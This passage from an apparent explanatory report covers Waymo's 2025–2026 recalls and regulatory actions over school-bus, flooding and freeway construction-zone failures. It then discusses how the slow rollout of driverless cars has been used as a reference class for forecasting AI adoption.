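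Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. These five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some cars ran the old software until November 17, but later violations are stronger evidence. The district reported another on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. By late January 2026 the count was 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, according to Education Week (2026).

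Waymo's explanation was also incomplete from the start. The company linked 12 citations to the conflict between the rules, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations, so at least seven of those either led to no citation or had some other cause.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them, found one such cause. It opened an investigation on January 23, 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident from January 12. Just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin bus that was picking up students from the other side of the road. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

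The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth human-driven car passed the bus. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it did the same.

The December recall could not have prevented this, because the car moved in response to a wrong answer, not to get out of the bus's way. But the software was also at fault, since it could not tell from its own sensors, in clear daylight, that the signals were on. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, which shows how poor human driving can be.

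On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. That is almost three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the repair. It will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

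The rate of violations could still have fallen sharply after the repair, even though most of them came later. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query, and the fleet grew in that time. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

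Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is encouraging, at least for Austin, where every bus has a camera. But schools were closed for much of the summer, and violations go uncited if no camera or police officer records them. Most likely, the November repair removed one cause of the violations and Waymo dealt with others during the winter, but NHTSA has not yet said so.

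### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, the day the NTSB opened its school-bus investigation, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off time. According to Waymo, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later.

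NHTSA then opened a preliminary evaluation, described in its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the place and time, given the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. This is separate from how fast the car can brake, since a car that reacts faster than any person may still be going too fast past a row of parked cars outside a school. NHTSA is also examining the speeds at which Waymo intends its cars to drive in school zones and what the car did after the impact. The agency had announced no result by November 2026.

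### The flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but it still drove in, just as an earlier car had detected a utility pole and failed to avoid it. The fault affected the fifth and sixth generations of the system.

Waymo had no software repair ready, so from the same day it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May. The interim measure is sensible, but it depends on predicting where flooding will occur, and it makes the service less available in bad weather.

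### Freeways

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. No company in the US had done so before, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Freeways have no crossings or traffic lights and few pedestrians, but road workers sometimes close lanes with cones and stand a few feet from fast traffic.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, a different failure that the improved tracking had not prevented. Waymo suspended freeway rides the next day.

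Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on June 17, lists two causes. The cars sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, since in both cases a usually sensible rule overrode a more important one.

The repair improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance could do for a car that had already entered a zone. Freeway rides began to return on June 25, and Waymo had updated every driverless car by June 29.

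Less than five months later, in November, three Waymo cars again entered an active construction closure, on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back all lanes of traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

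The DMV's order covers both the commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In practice it is much more severe than any of the federal recalls, which required no pause in service. The DMV had updated its rules in April and gained new enforcement tools, according to the California State Assembly (2026).

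Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Service on surface streets continued everywhere.

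To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. No report of a return had appeared by early December 2026. The DMV has good reason to ask for more than another software update, because Waymo had already made two rounds of corrections in the spring. Engineers can reproduce and test a narrow problem such as a pole in an alley, but road crews arrange cones, signs and trucks in so many ways that a car that handles the layouts from May may still misread others.

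### Violations without a collision

According to NHTSA, the Santa Monica investigation began with a crash report that Waymo had to file under the Standing General Order. The school-bus investigation began with media reports, and NHTSA listed zero crashes. When a Waymo car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the company has no crash to report. The violation doesn't raise the crash count on Waymo's Safety Impact Hub, but the trip's miles are still included in the mileage total.

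When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The Hub's pedestrian figures support a claim of roughly that size, but they don't answer the complaint. Drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may step out where they can't see, and on any one occasion this is unlikely. Suppose that one illegal pass in a thousand hits a child. The chance that Austin's 23 violations would produce at least one collision is then:

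1 − 0.999²³ ≈ 0.023

At about 2%, the lack of a collision is almost no evidence that the cars drove safely around buses. Austin could count the violations because it had a camera on every bus, and a district without cameras would have missed most of them.

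## Predictions of driverless cars since 2012 and their use in forecasting AI

Driverless cars spread more slowly than many of their developers expected, and writers on AI use that delay to estimate how long other AI systems will take to get from a good demonstration to everyday use. This is a form of reference-class forecasting, in which the forecaster looks at how long similar past projects took instead of adding up the time for each remaining step. A couple may have a sensible six-week schedule for renovating their kitchen, but if most of their neighbors' kitchens took twelve weeks, twelve is the better guess. The neighbors' times include delays that schedules leave out, such as burst pipes and late deliveries. The method works best with many past cases that clearly resemble the new one. Advanced AI has no agreed set of such cases, and driverless cars are only one candidate.

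### What people predicted

On September 25, 2012, California's governor visited Google to sign a law on testing driverless cars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that they could "count on one hand" the years before people would be able to experience the technology. *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (Mountain View Voice, 2012) reported that he expected a broad group of employees to test the cars within a year and the general public to get the technology "several years after that". *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reported a looser prediction from the same event, that driverless cars would be commercially available within a decade.

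The employees got their cars on time. Brin's five-year deadline passed in September 2017. Steve Mahan had ridden alone in Austin by then, but the public could not order a driverless ride until October 2020, so Brin missed the deadline if "people" meant the public. His ten-year prediction came true almost two years early, if a taxi ride in part of Phoenix counts as commercial availability. Brin can look too optimistic or fairly accurate, depending on which sentence from that day a writer quotes. He also mentioned that the software made him take over in construction zones, which he soon got tired of. Construction zones were still a problem in November 2026, when California barred Waymo from its freeways.

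In his March 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, who led the Google project, said that his son was 11 and could get a driver's license in four and a half years, and that the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". That October, Fortune (2015) asked him when people would be able to buy a driverless car. He indicated about four years and said his goal was for his son not to need a license.

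The claim that a car would be on sale in four years was a forecast, and it failed. In October 2019 Waymo's public taxi service still relied on safety drivers, and in 2026 the company still owned all its cars. A commitment or a goal is not quite a forecast. Living without a license is also a much harder test than taking a driverless ride, because it requires cars that go nearly everywhere.

In 2018 Waymo announced agreements for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. These were upper limits, so Waymo broke no promise by falling short, but they indicate the scale it was preparing for. In October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars of all kinds, or 5% of the combined 82,000. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 and was building 2,000 more, for a total of 3,500 out of a possible 20,000.

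Other companies also predicted driverless cars too early. Brooks reproduces 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had deadlines in or before 2025, and he counts all of those as failures.

Brooks's own predictions, which he published on January 1, 2018 and has scored every year since, have held up better. This is partly because most state that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they can fail only if it happens early. One that arguably failed was his prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pickup and drop-off points before 2032. He acknowledges that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he doesn't concede the prediction, because remote staff help the cars and because the cars often stop somewhere other than where he asked. The objection about stopping places fits his original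 wording, but the one about remote staff adds an unwritten condition that he says everyone took for granted in 2018.

### Christiano's lost bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet in early 2016 that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He offered even odds and made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone he talked to disagreed with him. That April he put the probability at 60%. He lost, and explained why in *Self-driving car bets* (2023).

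When he wrote the post, he thought only Phoenix might qualify. Readers suggested the count could reach eight, still short of ten, if it included cities where Cruise, a rival service owned by General Motors, was operating or planned to. Another reader objected that Cruise carried many of its San Francisco users only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and only in half the city.

Christiano had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He now thinks he underestimated how much ten cities would require and gave too little weight to experts, who knew of obstacles they couldn't easily put into words. He also thinks the pandemic set ride-hailing back. With the same evidence, he would now give a probability of 30–40%, and he considers 10% about as unreasonable as his original 60%.

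He rejects the common view that the whole field was wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he had asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. But his sample was small and informal, and the executives on Brooks's list were much more optimistic in public.

Waymo alone reached ten metropolitan areas by June 2026, almost three years after the deadline. Christiano had expected this to take about seven years, and it took a little over ten. The last few areas were added quickly, since *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article from April, listed only six cities where anyone with a smartphone could hail a Waymo car.

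In a comment below his post, he gave a median forecast of early 2026, 2.5 years away, for when a member of the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He was also willing to repeat the bet at even odds with a deadline of July 2028. Waymo had clearly met that condition by September 2026, so his median was several months too early, but he would have won the new bet almost two years before its deadline.

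One lost bet at nearly even odds should not change anyone's mind very much. Suppose that someone in 2016 had been undecided between Christiano's view, which gave the ten cities a 60% chance, and a skeptical view that gave them 30%. The ten cities did not arrive in time. Christiano's view had given that outcome a 40% chance and the skeptical view 70%, so the probability that the skeptical view is the better one becomes:

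0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40) ≈ 0.64

The probability of the skeptical view rises only from 50% to 64%. Christiano likewise came to trust skeptical estimates somewhat more without becoming a skeptic. In the same post he gave a roughly 30% chance that transformative AI, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert, would exist by July 2033. He wrote that the AI researchers he respected most thought this too low, whereas the people he knew in self-driving had thought 30% by 2023 too high.

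### How long the delay was

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had taken a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and had thought the technology was very close. He also pointed out that Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. The delay from demonstration to service depends heavily on which demonstration and which service one chooses:

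| Starting point | To public driverless rides, October 2020 | To ten metropolitan areas, June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carnegie Mellon's truck, 1986 | 34 years | 40 years |
| Start of Google's project, January 2009 | 12 years | 17 years |
| Google's disclosure, October 2010 | 10 years | 16 years |
| Karpathy's ride, about 2014 | 6 years | 12 years |

The October 2020 column is the relevant one for forecasting when AI will first do some job without supervision. June 2026 is more relevant for forecasting the effect on the economy, and even that may be too early. Karpathy refuses to say that self-driving took a decade, because he won't consider it finished until it works at such a scale that people don't have to get a driver's license.

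### Why the delay might apply to other AI

Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99% of the time has two. He thinks each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. His team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years.

Urmson's 2015 talk gives an idea of how many nines a car needs. He estimated that human drivers make a mistake leading to an accident about once every 100,000 miles, and that a self-driving system makes about 1,000 decisions per mile. To match people, it can therefore afford one such mistake in

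100,000 × 1,000 = 100,000,000 decisions

or eight nines. If a 90% success rate is enough for a demonstration, seven-eighths of the work remains.

Karpathy's idea that each added nine of reliability takes equal effort helps explain why demonstrations mislead, but it is an impression rather than a measurement. The number of nines also depends on whether one counts decisions, miles or trips. In 2012 Brin said that Google's cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention. That is only a factor of two from Urmson's figure for people, yet driverless service for the public was eight years away. The 50,000 miles may have been an unusually good stretch, and the cars had human help in some situations, where much of the remaining work probably was.

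Karpathy expects the same slow gains in reliability in serious software engineering, where one error can expose the personal data of millions, but not in casual programming, where failures do little harm. He also argued that Waymo had moved its drivers out of sight rather than removed them, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of its system. The staffing figures that Waymo gave Senator Markey four months later show that he was mostly wrong.

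Brooks has a better example when he emphasizes the people who support the cars remotely. On December 20, 2025, a power outage darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Staff could probably have answered a few test cars promptly, so the problem came from the number of cars in service.

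Brooks argues more broadly that research ideas, hype and large deployments move at different speeds, and that people wrongly expect deployments to keep up with the other two. He applies the history of self-driving cars to humanoid robots. He predicts that most of the early companies will quietly close, and that the survivors will redefine the product as something easier to build while keeping its name.

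The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit, so a sudden breakthrough in methods need not have a sudden effect on the economy.

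Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of how slowly a method can become a product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself and learning from the results. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better software allows driving in more realistic conditions, which provides better data for the next version. But a developer can put only as many cars on the road as the current version can drive safely, a limit that doesn't apply to chess because a bad move hurts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is why the loop took over two decades. They expect slow adoption wherever errors have serious consequences, and they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

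### Replies

Christiano had already answered part of this argument in 2023, when he said that driving is unusual even among human jobs because most minutes are easy and the most important thing is to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can test their code and think it over before anyone uses it. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo made a similar distinction in his August 2026 interview with Axios, saying that physical AI has no refresh button and its makers have to live with the consequences.

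This reply is convincing for work that someone can easily check before it does any harm. It is weaker for Karpathy's example of a security flaw, which may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that errors in many tasks are less serious than errors in driving. But they think those errors are still serious enough to make learning on the job difficult, and that much of what workers know exists only inside their organizations, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many jobs resemble driving.

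Patel suggested to Karpathy that driverless cars had spent much of their long development learning to perceive the world and respond sensibly to unfamiliar scenes. Language models already have some of this general understanding, so giving them a new job might be more like taking a working driverless car to another city. Waymo's nine new markets in 2026 show how quickly a working system can expand. Karpathy wasn't sure the comparison held, because the models of October 2025 still had many gaps.

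Karpathy accepted Patel's point about cost. Another robotaxi requires another car, while another copy of a language model requires only computing power, and Karpathy said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He also largely agreed that cars have to use small models because they must respond so quickly, a limit that most office work doesn't have.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their choice of reference class. It argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI will continue the pattern of past technologies, since the impacts may be gradual only at first. This is a fair objection to the inference, but it doesn't show that AI will speed up.

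Waymo grew quickly after its slow start. Its total rider-only mileage rose from 7.14 million in October 2023 to 271.3 million in June 2026, a 38-fold increase in 32 months, or a doubling about every six months. Someone who extrapolated from the disappointments of July 2023 would have missed nearly all of this growth. Waymo's fleet has grown more slowly. Brooks cites an estimate of about 1,800 cars in August 2025, and Waymo had about 4,000 fourteen months later. Brooks's next test is whether driverless taxis reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028, which he thinks is unlikely. If each of Waymo's 14 metropolitan areas counts as one city, Waymo would have to expand more than threefold by the end of 2027.

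Christiano's last objection is that driverless cars are a single example. Narayanan and Kapoor give others, including electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work. This example strengthens the case for slow adoption, but it shows how fast businesses reorganize and is weak evidence of how soon an AI system will be reliable enough to use.
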